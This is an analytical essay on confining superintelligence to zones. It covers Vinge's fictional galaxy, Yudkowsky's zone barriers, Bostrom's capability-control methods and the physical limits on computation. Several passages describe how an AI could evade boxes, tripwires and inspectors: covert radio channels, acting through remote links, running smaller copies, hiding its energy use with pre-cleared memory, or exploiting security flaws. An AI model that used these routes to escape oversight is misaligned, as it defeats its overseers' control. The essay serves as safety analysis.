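# Limiting superintelligence by place: zones, boundaries and the problem of enforcing them

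## What does it mean to limit a superintelligence by place?

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Limiting one by place means letting it exist and use all its powers in some regions, while in others those powers fail or go unused, so that humans and lesser minds can live there unthreatened. The idea is best known from science fiction, but related ideas appear in schemes for dividing the cosmos between humans and machines, in research on isolating AI systems, and in plans to keep advanced AI at licensed sites.

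Here, a zone is a physical or digital region in which some abilities are supposed to fail or go unused. A higher zone permits more ability than a lower one. The boundary between them may be a law of nature, a barrier, a permission system or an agreement.

### Vinge's galaxy

Vinge (1992) developed the idea most fully in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and is famous for predicting a technological singularity, the moment when superhuman intelligence arrives and the human era ends. According to Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, Vinge's best guesses about the future kept leading to a world he couldn't describe, and he used the zones to avoid that problem. "The Zones notion is just a fiction to make these stories possible," he said in an interview with McCauley (2009), *Vernor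 Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*. Clute (2020), introducing a reissue of the novel, traces the device to Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954), in which the solar system drifts out of a region of space that had always dulled human thought.

Vinge's galaxy has four concentric zones, and the farther a zone is from the center, the more advanced the intelligence and technology it allows. The innermost zone, the Unthinking Depths, allows only minimal intelligence. A crew that strays in becomes too stupid to operate its ship, so it never leaves. The next zone, the Slow Zone, contains Earth. Human-level brains work there, but true artificial intelligence and faster-than-light travel and communication are impossible. All of these are possible in the Beyond, where millions of species trade and argue through a galactic network. The outermost zone, the Transcend, is home to the superintelligences, which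 the novel calls Powers. A civilization of the Beyond that passes its own singularity moves there, and its former neighbors can no longer understand what it does. The change between zones is gradual. As a ship descends toward the center, its computers and software work less and less well, and machines are impaired more than brains.

The story starts with human researchers who set up a laboratory just inside the Transcend, beside an archive that has been sealed for about five billion years. They mean to be careful. They have brought their own clean computers, and they regard a link to the wider network as risky. The archive itself is not alive and runs no programs of its own. But the researchers follow the recipes they find in it, the recipes yield better machines, and after about a year the laboratory's network has turned into a malevolent Power, the Blight. One ship escapes, carrying children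 and the Countermeasure, a device from the same archive.

Later the Blight kills another Power, Old One. As it dies, Old One loads a plan into Pham Nuwen, a man it had rebuilt from old remains, and Pham carries the plan down to the edge of the Slow Zone, where Old One could never have functioned. He does not fully understand it, but it guides him well enough to start the Countermeasure, which pushes the boundary of the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. The expansion destroys the Blight, but it also destroys every civilization in its path that depended on machines that no longer work, and trillions die.

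### Other reasons a superintelligence might keep away

Six years after the novel, *List of Zone Barriers* (Yudkowsky, 1998) gathered fourteen reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone, have little to do with it, or act to preserve the world as it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a founder of AI alignment research, posted the list to a mailing list, partly as a service to science fiction writers. He rated each barrier, none higher than "moderate probability".

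One of the two entries at that level is Leakage, the idea that our universe may be both inhospitable to superintelligences and easy to escape. Any new superintelligence would then leave at once, and humanity would keep an untouched world, perhaps with some strange artifacts. The Embrace of Tides, borrowed from the novelist David Brin, also works through preference. In this scenario, minds come to like strong gravitational gradients as they mature, and they move toward neutron stars and black holes. Yudkowsky rated it slightly plausible, reasoning that a universe with so many kinds of place probably has some that superintelligences prefer.

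The Mortal/Singularity Compact is a bargain in which each superintelligence gives a quintillionth of its capacity to the species that created it, because one species in a quintillion can check, before entering its own singularity, how earlier superintelligences behaved. Yudkowsky gave this a low probability. In Conflicts between Powers, which he thought only very slightly plausible, rival superintelligences each want Earth to go their own way and block the others. Because it is easier to abort an effort than to make one, little happens on Earth for a long time. An expanded version of the list, in Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998), adds the Pause, in which a group that gets advanced nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else confiscates the rest of the world's advanced technology and declares a thousand-year holiday.

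Yudkowsky judged Vinge's zones "not plausible". He admired the audacity of ruling that transcendent thought cannot occur except at the galaxy's fringes, and tried to explain it by imagining an enormous mind at the core that uses up whatever substance thought runs on, leaving more of it further out. But he concluded, "I do not see how this would happen outside of science fiction."

Yudkowsky's ratings that depend on motives have held up poorly, judged by his own later views. In 1998 he held that goals programmed by humans would almost certainly not survive once a machine became superintelligent. He put an 85% chance on there being a point past which "logical" goals were certain to win, at least for machines that humans could design. He therefore ranked the last item on his list, superintelligences that keep arbitrary goals, perhaps ones given them by humans, near the bottom. Alignment, the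 effort to make an AI system's aims match those that its makers or humanity intend, assumes that such goals can last. If they can, a superintelligence might stay out of a region because its designers made it want to. The rating of Vinge's version concerns physics, so it does not depend on whether goals last.

### Why anyone would want a zone

Safety is the obvious reason to limit a superintelligence by place, but Yudkowsky has offered another. His essay *Amputation of Destiny* discusses the Culture, the fictional society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where benevolent superintelligences called Minds run the great ships and population centers while humans live for about four centuries in health and comfort. Yudkowsky complains that the Minds, though no menace to these people, have usurped the role of main character. The Culture justifies its easy life by its good works among less advanced civilizations,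 yet a Mind could do any of that work better and faster than a human. He finds the same flaw in Narnia, where the children fight the White Witch but the lion Aslan defeats her.

He concludes that minds of human level, with human emotions, "shouldn't be competing on a level playing field with superintelligences." Either the superintelligences stay off the local playing field, or whoever designs the smaller minds gives them emotions that can bear being overshadowed. Keeping superintelligences off the local field would effectively create a zone, though the essay contains no plan for one. His practical advice was to build the first superintelligence without sentience, if possible, and to let people grow smarter at a pace that suits them.

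One commenter objected that among six billion people somebody will want to become a Mind immediately, and that restricting one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for it is an odd moral stance. I think zones handle this objection better than the essay does, because the impatient person can leave for a higher zone instead of being held back. Another commenter thought the Culture's humans do need the Minds, to protect them from other humans who would seize power. This is harder to answer, because a region without superintelligences still has ambitious humans, and if only a superintelligence can restrain them, the zone can't exclude superintelligences entirely.

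The two motives ask for different things. A kindly Mind that drops in to help endangers nobody, and it still takes over the field.

### Boxes and zones

Most of the technical thinking about restricting AI systems has been about boxes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), described a "control problem", that of getting an artificial agent to act as its developers wish, and sorted the answers into two families. One, motivation selection, shapes what the system wants, and so belongs to alignment. The other is capability control, which limits what the system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, and a longer summary by John Danaher for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies) go through Bostrom's four main methods of capability control:

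- Boxing narrows the channels through which the system senses and affects the world, at the extreme to typed questions with yes-or-no answers.
- Incentive methods arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation pays better than defection.
- Stunting weakens the system itself, with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow supply of data.
- Tripwires are tests and monitors that shut the system down if it tries to break out, gains an unexpected ability or begins to represent its goals differently.

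Each method has known weaknesses. An AI in a sealed room might produce radio waves by moving electrons around in its processors, so the room needs a cage that blocks radio. An unintended path for information to leave a system is called a covert channel. Stunting a system too much leaves it no smarter than ordinary software, while stunting it too little lets it overcome the handicap.

Bostrom's main example of an incentive is an AI that wants only cryptographic tokens, which its makers hand out one at a time. The first token is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can ever have, the next is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the AI believes it has less than a 1% risk of losing the next token if it cooperates, and at least a 2% risk if it defects. Cooperation is then worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the maximum from the next token alone. If failed defection means losing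 all future tokens, defection is worth at most 0.98, however much the AI would gain by succeeding. So the AI cooperates, though only narrowly. But this result depends on what the AI believes about its makers. Danaher reports Bostrom's worry that it might come to distrust them, or fear that they will lose power or make a mistake, and take precautions that are dangerous to everyone else.

Unlike a box, which confines one system wherever it is, a zone removes the powers of any system that enters it and leaves them intact elsewhere. In principle this fixes a serious defect of boxes. The reading-group guide notes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem mostly to stall a superintelligence, because they keep its owner from using it to full capacity, and then somebody less careful builds an unconstrained one that overtakes it. With a zone, the owner can still use the machine to full capacity outside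 the zone, and the less careful builder's machine also loses its powers when it enters.

The drawback is that a zone is much harder to enforce than a box. The keeper of a box knows what is in it, but a zone has to work against anything that arrives, including machines nobody has designed yet and whatever the full-strength minds just outside can think of to send in.

### Nature, enforcers and agreements

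Nature, an enforcer or an agreement between the parties can set the limits on a zone. In Vinge's galaxy nature sets them, so nobody has to apply them. An enforcer is the person, institution or machine that detects and stops breaches of a boundary. Examples are a regulator who applies a compute cap (a legal or technical limit on the computation used to train or run an AI system), the nanotechnologists of the Pause and, at the extreme, the superintelligence that does the policing in Yudkowsky's later Sysop Scenario. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge thought that humans could not enforce limits on a faster mind for long. The parties agree on the limits in the Mortal/Singularity Compact and in Stratified Utopia, a recent scheme for dividing the cosmos between different ways of living.

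Leakage and the Embrace of Tides do not fit anywhere here. I would not call them limits, since a superintelligence that stays away because it prefers another place can change its mind.

The kinds of limit available depend on how many powers there are at the top. Bostrom (1998), replying to Yudkowsky's list, defined a singleton as a power that faces no external competition, so that only physical nature and its own self-imposed standards constrain its behavior. No enforcer can hold a singleton to a boundary, because nobody can overrule it. If one forms, only physical limits and its own standards would protect the people in the lower zones.

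### Four conditions for a zone

The later sections test each proposal against four conditions: loss, separation, enforcement and stability. This test is original to this reference. Vinge's galaxy is a good first case because he could give it any physics he liked.

*Loss* means that an agent entering a lower zone loses the ability that the zone excludes, whatever equipment it brings. Vinge's galaxy does well here, because a Power cannot think as a Power in the Beyond, let alone in the Slow Zone. But the gradient that limits a Power also ruins the computers of a harmless freighter and, in the Depths, takes away the crew's ability to think.

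*Separation* means that the lower zone stays free of what minds in the higher zone have made. An export is anything made in a higher zone, whether a plan, a program, a device or an argument, that still works in a lower one. The novel's galaxy fails this condition badly. Old One's plan works in Pham's head after Old One is dead. The Countermeasure has no mind, so it violates no constraint of the lower zones, and it still does what its builders wanted. The Skroderiders, plantlike traders, get about on ancient mechanical carts. *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending*, a 1997 mailing-list post by a reader of the novel, observes that no intelligence of the Beyond could have designed these carts or can even understand them. Through the carts, the Blight can take over every Skroderider alive.

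Vinge shows the mechanism most plainly in the opening chapter, although that scene takes place in the Transcend. The crew of a fleeing frigate have shut off most of its sensors because they know the danger of communicating with the Blight. The Blight shines a laser on a sensor that the ship must monitor to make its jump, and uses a flaw planted earlier to get its agents aboard. On the ship's primitive computers, those agents are less intelligent than a human, but they do not need to be smarter because the Blight has already worked out what they should do.

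*Enforcement* means detecting and stopping breaches, even by the strongest party with a reason to attempt one. A law of nature is ideal for this, because no bribe or argument can suspend it. But the law in Vinge's novel limits only what comes down into the lower zones. It doesn't stop the researchers from flying up past the boundary to the archive, and that trip leads to the disaster. The novel's characters also do not know whether the zones are natural. The 1997 post suggests that somebody may have built the Beyond and the Slow Zone as nurseries to protect young civilizations, but it also mentions a hint that other galaxies have the same pattern, which would suggest a natural cause. If somebody did build the zones, the galaxy has an enforcer, and the safety of everyone in the lower zones depends on what that enforcer decides.

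*Stability* means that loss, separation and enforcement hold for as long as anyone relies on them, even when somebody stands to gain by moving the boundary. In Vinge's galaxy the borders drift even in quiet times, so ships that work near the Slow Zone often carry a slower-than-light engine and cold-sleep beds in case the border passes over them and the way back takes many lifetimes. The Countermeasure moves the boundary deliberately. It first draws the boundary inward, dimming a sun to power the maneuver, so that the region around it briefly counts as the High Beyond and the Blight's approaching fleet, almost two days away, comes within minutes of arriving. The boundary then moves back out past where it started, stranding the fleet thirty light-years short of its target, a journey of about a thousand years at the speeds still possible. It also passes over the civilizations further out, killing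 people who had mostly never left their own zone.

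## Could physics or scarce resources set the limit?

Nobody has to enforce a law of nature, which is much of the appeal of Vinge's zones. Real physics limits thinking machines because erasing information takes energy, signals travel no faster than light, and a working computer has to get rid of its heat. A zone would require one of these limits to be tighter in some places than in others, and to stop a superintelligence while leaving people able to think.

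### Energy, light and heat

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer cannot erase a bit of information without releasing heat. The minimum is

E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, traces the limit to the second law of thermodynamics. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of the machine into one, which lowers its entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least what the machine loses, and they gain it as heat.

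Landauer's minimum applies only to steps that destroy information. A computer that adds two numbers and keeps just the sum destroys information, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum. If it also keeps one of the two numbers, it can run the step backwards, and the minimum no longer applies. Carlsmith reports that such reversible computing could in principle carry out any computation, with a manageable amount of extra time and memory. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, doubt that it could run fast enough for a superintelligence.

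The speed of light limits how large a quick mind can be. Light travels 16 centimeters in one clock cycle of NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). A mind spread across the solar system would wait minutes or hours for signals from its own parts. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) compares this with the brain, whose response time of about a tenth of a second reflects its size and the speed of nerve signals. An agent can place copies of itself far apart and let each act alone, but copies that need to agree must wait for one another's messages. However much computing power a mind has, it can therefore use only a limited amount before a given deadline.

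Heat is one limit, because nearly every joule a computer consumes ends up as heat that has to be carried away. Even the brain has little spare cooling capacity. According to Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, it sheds its 20 watts through less than a liter of blood a minute, and the blood arrives already at body temperature. In a vacuum, a machine can lose heat only by radiating it, and a perfectly black surface at 300 K radiates about 460 watts per square meter.

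### What changes from place to place

As far as anyone has measured, Boltzmann's constant and the speed of light are the same at the center of the galaxy as at its edge. Places differ only in how much energy and material is available, how warm they are, and how far they are from everything else.

Temperature creates a weak version of Vinge's geography. Far from any star, where a machine can shed heat into surroundings at about 3 K, erasing a bit takes roughly a hundredth of the energy it takes on Earth. A refrigerator can't create the same advantage in a warm place, because it must use at least as much energy as the colder computer saves. But this difference only makes computing in warm regions less efficient and doesn't prevent it. The advantage also goes to machines rather than people, who cannot live at 3 K.

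### The problem of the human brain

The main difficulty for any natural zone is that people have to be able to think in it. The argument goes as follows:

1. A human brain thinks on about 20 watts, at body temperature.
2. A brain is a physical object, so physics allows an object to do that much thinking on that much power.
3. If such an object can grow, somebody can in principle build a machine that is equally efficient.
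4. A region with enough power for many people has enough for many such machines.
5. Many such machines, working together, would far exceed any single human.

If all this is right, physics permits a superintelligence wherever it permits a human town. Vinge's Slow Zone is an exception only because he invented a law for it that lets neurons function but disables machines doing the same work, and no known physical law has that effect.

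Estimates of the brain's power use differ little. Carlsmith gives 10 to 20 watts, and Stiefel and Coggan give 12. Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, adds that nobody yet knows why the brain is so efficient. That is a problem for engineers, but it doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that brains exist.

Whether somebody could build an equal is more open, though the physical margin is wide. Takahashi estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second and that an ordinary arithmetic operation must lose about 10⁻¹⁸ joules by erasing bits. Together, these figures put the minimum power for the brain's calculations at about a hundredth of a watt. Sandberg also warns against treating the brain as the most efficient design possible. A person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items that a computer can sort in microseconds, because human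 thought handles the task through layers of machinery that evolved for other things.

The step from many machines to a superintelligence is the weakest. Ten thousand human-level machines might add up to a large company instead of a great mind. Light delay isn't an obstacle at this scale, because a signal crosses a building 100 meters wide in a third of a microsecond. Takahashi's doubts are about whether one agent could dominate all the others. He describes four possible futures: a singleton, where one agent does dominate; a multipolar world, where treaties or rivalry prevent a singleton for the time being but don't rule it out; an ecosystem of interdependent agents whose improvement levels off before any of them can dominate; and an upper bound, where machines never reach human level. To dominate, an agent must predict its rivals faster than they can act. Many prediction problems get exponentially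 harder as they get larger, so even a huge increase in computing power improves prediction only slightly, and distance limits how much of that power the agent can use in time.

Takahashi thinks reversible computing might get around the energy limit, but he finds the speed of light a much stricter constraint. If he is right, physics may stop one mind from running the whole galaxy in real time. That would protect against a singleton, but it would still allow superhuman machines in every inhabited region.

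### Is present hardware as efficient as a brain?

In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that a computer with the brain's capacity would need more than 10 terawatts, about half of humanity's power consumption at the time, and that computers would take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. Sandberg replied that this estimate implied the brain performs about 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, which is higher than most estimates.

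Recent comparisons find a much smaller gap, and they disagree about whether brains or AI hardware are more energy-efficient. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) finds the brain roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than AI hardware under real workloads. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) instead compares energy per word. A 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word when a person speaks 200 words a minute, and the twelve language models in the paper, running on H100s and newer chips, used less.

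The favorable result for machines depends on serving many users in one batch, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model's parameters from memory, whereas a brain is efficient with one train of thought. Learning also takes far more energy for machines than for people. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years.

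Much of the disagreement is over how much computation the brain does, rather than over the chips. Sharma puts it at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, while Olin-Ammentorp's figures imply 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴. Sandberg had remarked that picking a number of operations for the brain and converting it to energy "will give you any answer you want."

Chips also have room to improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional designs could reach at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take a factor of about five. That is about 200 times better than the H100. Ordinary progress is enough to close the brain's lead if it is near the bottom of Sharma's range, but if it is near the top, conventional chips will probably never close it and engineers will need another kind of hardware. Neither case gives a physical reason for machines to stay behind.

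### A region with one megawatt

Suppose a region has one megawatt for all its computing, about what 800 American homes draw on average. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data center built around its current Rubin chips holds 40,000 of them and performs 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision. One megawatt would therefore power 400 chips, which would perform 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at peak. Sharma's working value for real workloads, 10¹² operations per joule, would give about a seventh of that.

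Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and sees less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

| Hardware running on one megawatt | Operations per second (8-bit) | Brains at 10¹⁵ each | Brains at 10¹⁷ each | Brains at 10²¹ each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
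| Rubin chips at peak speed | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 7,000 | 70 | 0.007 |
| Conventional chips at their estimated ceiling | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 million | 12,000 | about 1 |
| Irreversible computing at Landauer's limit, 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 35 billion | 350 million | 35,000 |

The middle row converts Ho and colleagues' 4-bit ceiling to 8 bits, using their assumption that energy use rises with the square of precision. The bottom row is based on Landauer's limit, at which a megawatt could erase 3.5 × 10²⁶ bits each second at 300 K. With ten erasures per operation, a rough figure from Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), that megawatt could perform about five million times as many operations per second as it does with the Rubin chips.

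Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic. The 400 chips have about 120 terabytes of fast memory in total, while Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes. By that measure, a megawatt of chips could store the synaptic information of between a fifth of a brain and two brains. Copies of one mind can share most of their memory, so the region could more easily run a thousand copies of one mind than a thousand different minds.

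Stiefel and Coggan conclude that a superintelligence on present-day semiconductors would need far more energy than human civilization has, although they don't think one is impossible in principle. On Rubin chips, the energy needed depends heavily on how much computation each brain requires. A million brains would take about 140 terawatts, seven times humanity's total consumption, if each required 10²¹ operations a second, but only 140 megawatts if each required 10¹⁵.

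A stricter limit would soon hurt the residents. A human body uses about 100 watts, so a town of 10,000 people needs about a megawatt in food alone. If a place naturally had too little energy for any machine to draw a megawatt, it could not feed that town either.

### Slower, smaller and easier to see

Scarcity still slows a mind down. If a brain really needs 10²¹ operations a second, the megawatt of Rubin chips would run one at less than a hundredth of human speed. Scarcity also limits what the region can make for itself. Forethought's note assumed that training a coming generation of AI models would take 10²⁹ operations, which the 400 chips would need about 450 years to perform at peak speed.

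That protection weakens as software improves, just as legal caps on computation do. The same note estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could perform in 40 hours. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore be trained inside the zone in that time. Forethought guesses that better software could eventually have the same effect as increasing computing power by about twelve orders of magnitude.

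Scarcity can also make a large machine conspicuous. Sharma recalls that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilizations by their energy use, wanted to know which would be detectable across interstellar distances. Radiating one megawatt of waste heat at 300 K takes about 2,200 square meters of ideal surface, which would stand out in a cold, dark region. But someone has to be watching and able to act on what they see, so the zone still needs an enforcer.

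Imports are a worse problem because an agent that arrives with its own reactor keeps its abilities, so scarcity fails the condition of loss. A model trained elsewhere needs only enough local power to run, and one that stays elsewhere and acts by remote control needs hardly any, though signal delay slows its responses.

Blank memory can serve as a kind of fuel. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) describes a machine that receives a zeroed memory register and writes data into it with a reversible operation. If the machine works slowly enough, the heat it releases can be arbitrarily small, because someone outside has already used energy to clear the register. An inspector who measured only power input and heat output could miss a machine supplied with blank memory.

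The resources just outside a poor region also matter. Jessica Taylor's essay *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and argues that advanced machines will want it more as building material than as a source of power. She relies on a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd, in which a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in the form of mass. Carlsmith reports that the maximum for one kilogram is 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, in a device whose memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

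Taylor expects machines to convert at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, fuel and supporting equipment within 10,000 years. If many agents compete, each gains by taking material before the others do. If they coordinate, they might hesitate over decisions that are hard to reverse, but she thinks they would go ahead because they could convert the machines into something else later. The forecast assumes engineering that nobody knows how to do, and minds that want nearly all the computation they can get. Converting the machines later would also do little for people who need the sunlight in the meantime. Even if those people lived in a region with too few resources to support a superintelligence, one outside the region could still deprive them of sunlight.

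## Can an ability be made to stop working when its owner enters a zone?

No known law of physics disables a superintelligence while sparing the people around it, so anyone who wants an AI to lose its ability on entering a zone must engineer that loss. The method depends on where the ability comes from, which is partly the hardware the AI runs on, partly the knowledge it holds, and partly the actions that people and other machines allow it to take.

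A boundary affects a superintelligence's hardware, knowledge and permissions differently. Most of its hardware stays behind, because a data center cannot travel with it. Its knowledge is stored in the model's parameters, and a pocket-sized disk can carry much of it into the zone. Its permissions stop working at the border unless the zone renews them, because a password or laboratory key is useful only where someone accepts it.

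### Eight chips and a radio link

Suppose a superintelligence uses all 40,000 Rubin chips in NVIDIA's example of a 100-megawatt data center, and tries to act in a zone that permits only eight. Inspections, or chips that stop working outside approved places, enforce the limit. Eight chips draw about 20 kilowatts, perform 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at peak and have 2.3 terabytes of fast memory.

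The system can send a smaller copy into the zone. How much the copy loses depends on why the original needed 40,000 chips. If the original was thousands of copies of one model working side by side, and that model fits on eight chips, the system can send in one copy that is as intelligent as before but works without the others. At one byte per parameter, the eight chips' 2.3 terabytes of memory can hold a model with about two trillion parameters and leave some memory free for its work.

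A single mind larger than that has to shrink. It can store its parameters less precisely, prune the parts it doesn't need for its task, or train a small model to imitate the large one (distillation). Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) that pruning can work better than distillation for moving a particular skill from a large general model into a small specialized one. The system could also keep most of its parameters on disk and load them a piece at a time, which would make it slower but not less intelligent.

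Eight chips may also be enough for human-level thought. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second can match a brain, in which case eight chips running at peak speed equal 140 brains. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷, they equal little more than one. A limit of eight chips also gets weaker as chips improve.

The system's other option is to stay outside the zone, with all its hardware, and act inside it over a communications link. The only disadvantage is delay, which is very short on Earth because a signal in optical fiber reaches the far side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a reply takes 2.6 seconds. A signal to Mars takes 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits, and a reply takes 6 to 45 minutes. In a day, a system on Earth could complete about 34,000 exchanges with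 a machine on the Moon, but only 32 to 240 with one on Mars.

Those delays rule out work that needs a quick response, such as steering a car through traffic on Mars from Earth or reacting to a guard who has just walked in. But a mind 45 minutes away can still design machines, manage a company and write persuasive letters. It would probably run a small copy of itself on the eight chips to handle anything urgent, while the large mind outside did the planning. The agents that the Blight sends aboard the frigate in Vinge's novel work much like this. A limit on hardware therefore removes little ability unless the zone also controls the link.

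### How far does intelligence get without control?

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, thinks that intelligence is the wrong thing to limit in the first place. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, breaks an agent's competence into three parts:

competence = IKC + KC + C

Here, I is intelligence, K is knowledge relevant to the task, and C is control, the actions the agent can take with its current permissions, tools and physical access. Each is a score from 0 to 1. IKC stands for discovering something new and acting on it, and KC for following a known procedure. C alone stands for acting without much understanding, like a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state. Because every term contains C, an agent with no control has no competence, however intelligent it is.

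Intelligence needs knowledge to work on. Luuk's example is Archimedes, who was perhaps as gifted as Einstein but could not have arrived at relativity because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no Michelson–Morley experiment. A superintelligence that lacks some crucial fact about the physical world likewise has to wait for an experiment.

Luuk uses this to question the idea of a fast takeoff, in which a new superintelligence gains decisive power within minutes or weeks. To cause a catastrophe that quickly, the system must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it fast, quickly use it to gain control over something dangerous, and then misuse that control. If the knowledge has to come from physical experiments, he expects getting it to take months or years.

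He also derives a limit on how much intelligence can speed up discovery. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a fraction r are productive. With probability β it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive hypothesis at each step is β + (1 − β)r. If β₁ belongs to a more intelligent agent and β₂ to a less intelligent one, the first finds its next productive hypothesis faster by a factor of

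M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

When every hypothesis is productive (r = 1), picking well gains nothing, so M is 1. As r approaches zero, M approaches its upper limit, β₁/β₂. For β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.1, that limit is 9, and M is 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive and 8.3 if one in a hundred is.

Luuk tested this bound in a simulation. The agent has 100 real hypotheses about its world, some confirmed at the start, and it can test certain ones only after confirming others. Most scenarios also include worthless hypotheses. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Two scenarios add authorization delays to ten hypotheses on which many others depend, so testing each one takes 20 times as long as usual in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. Luuk ran every scenario 100 times at five levels of intelligence. The table shows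 the average time a "regular" agent (β = 0.1) and a "superintelligent" one (β = 0.9) each took to make every gain it could.

| Scenario | Known at start | Worthless hypotheses per real one | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
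| Digital, with authorization delays | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorization delays | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the easiest scenario, intelligence hardly helps because there are few wrong turns to avoid. Adding worthless hypotheses raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, almost entirely because they slow the regular agent. Luuk sees this as a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large advantage only on problems with many wrong turns, and in the physical world each test on such problems is slow.

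The authorization delays matter most for zones, because a zone can impose them on any visitor. They cut the superintelligent agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in the digital setting and from 8.9 times to 5.5 times in the physical one. Luuk concludes that such delays fall disproportionately on superintelligent agents. This is true in relative terms, since in the digital setting they make the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower. But they add more time to the regular agent's task, 56 units against 41. Even with the delays, the superintelligent agent finishes well before the regular agent does without them, so a zone that relied on delays like these would slow a superintelligence down but leave it ahead of everyone else.

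### What the ceiling assumes

Part of the ceiling on intelligence comes from the definitions. Luuk sets I = 1 at the level beyond which more intelligence makes no real difference, so no agent can score higher. In the sum, raising I from 0 to 1 adds at most KC to a total that already contains KC + C. So the most intelligent possible agent is at most 50% more competent than an agent with the same knowledge and control but no intelligence. Luuk calls the sum an accounting device, not a calibrated law, but its form already favors his conclusion.

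The simulation has a similar cap. A perfect agent, with β = 1, finishes only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as one with β = 0.9, which Luuk takes as evidence that further intelligence would add little. But the perfect agent only picks the best available test each time. It can't design one experiment that settles ten questions, build a faster instrument or think of a hypothesis that isn't in the pool. Agents at every level therefore make about the same discoveries, just at different times. A mind far beyond the best humans would presumably discover things that humans never would.

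Luuk admits that the fixed time per test is the model's "strongest structural commitment." He defends it by arguing that a new instrument is itself a hypothesis, which somebody has to test at the old speed. That is true of the first instrument, but he also grants that later tests could then go much faster. The simulation leaves this out. The ceiling of 9 also depends on giving the regular agent a β of 0.1. Against an agent with a β of 0.0009, the ceiling is 1,000 and the speed-up in the digital scenario without delays is 77.

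He also concedes that purely digital work weakens the bottlenecks. The superintelligent agent needs 979 units of time in the physical setting but only 10.5 in the digital one, where tests run at computer speed. He proposes putting "physics in the loop" by requiring physical keys, or approval from several people, for the most dangerous digital actions. Signal delay also adds a physical constraint, but a weak one. If each unit in the digital scenario were a round trip to Mars at its most distant, the superintelligent agent would finish in about eight hours. Real problems surely take more steps than this simple model, but a delay of minutes per step would do little to stop an agent that wastes few attempts.

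A zone's permissions are only as reliable as the security of the machines that check them. A more basic worry is that every complex system may contain a flaw that gives an intruder full control, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that, if so, restricting control is futile and only alignment is left. But he does not think superintelligence alone makes control futile, because the intruder must also get the information and access needed to use the flaw before anyone reacts, and whether it can do so varies between systems.

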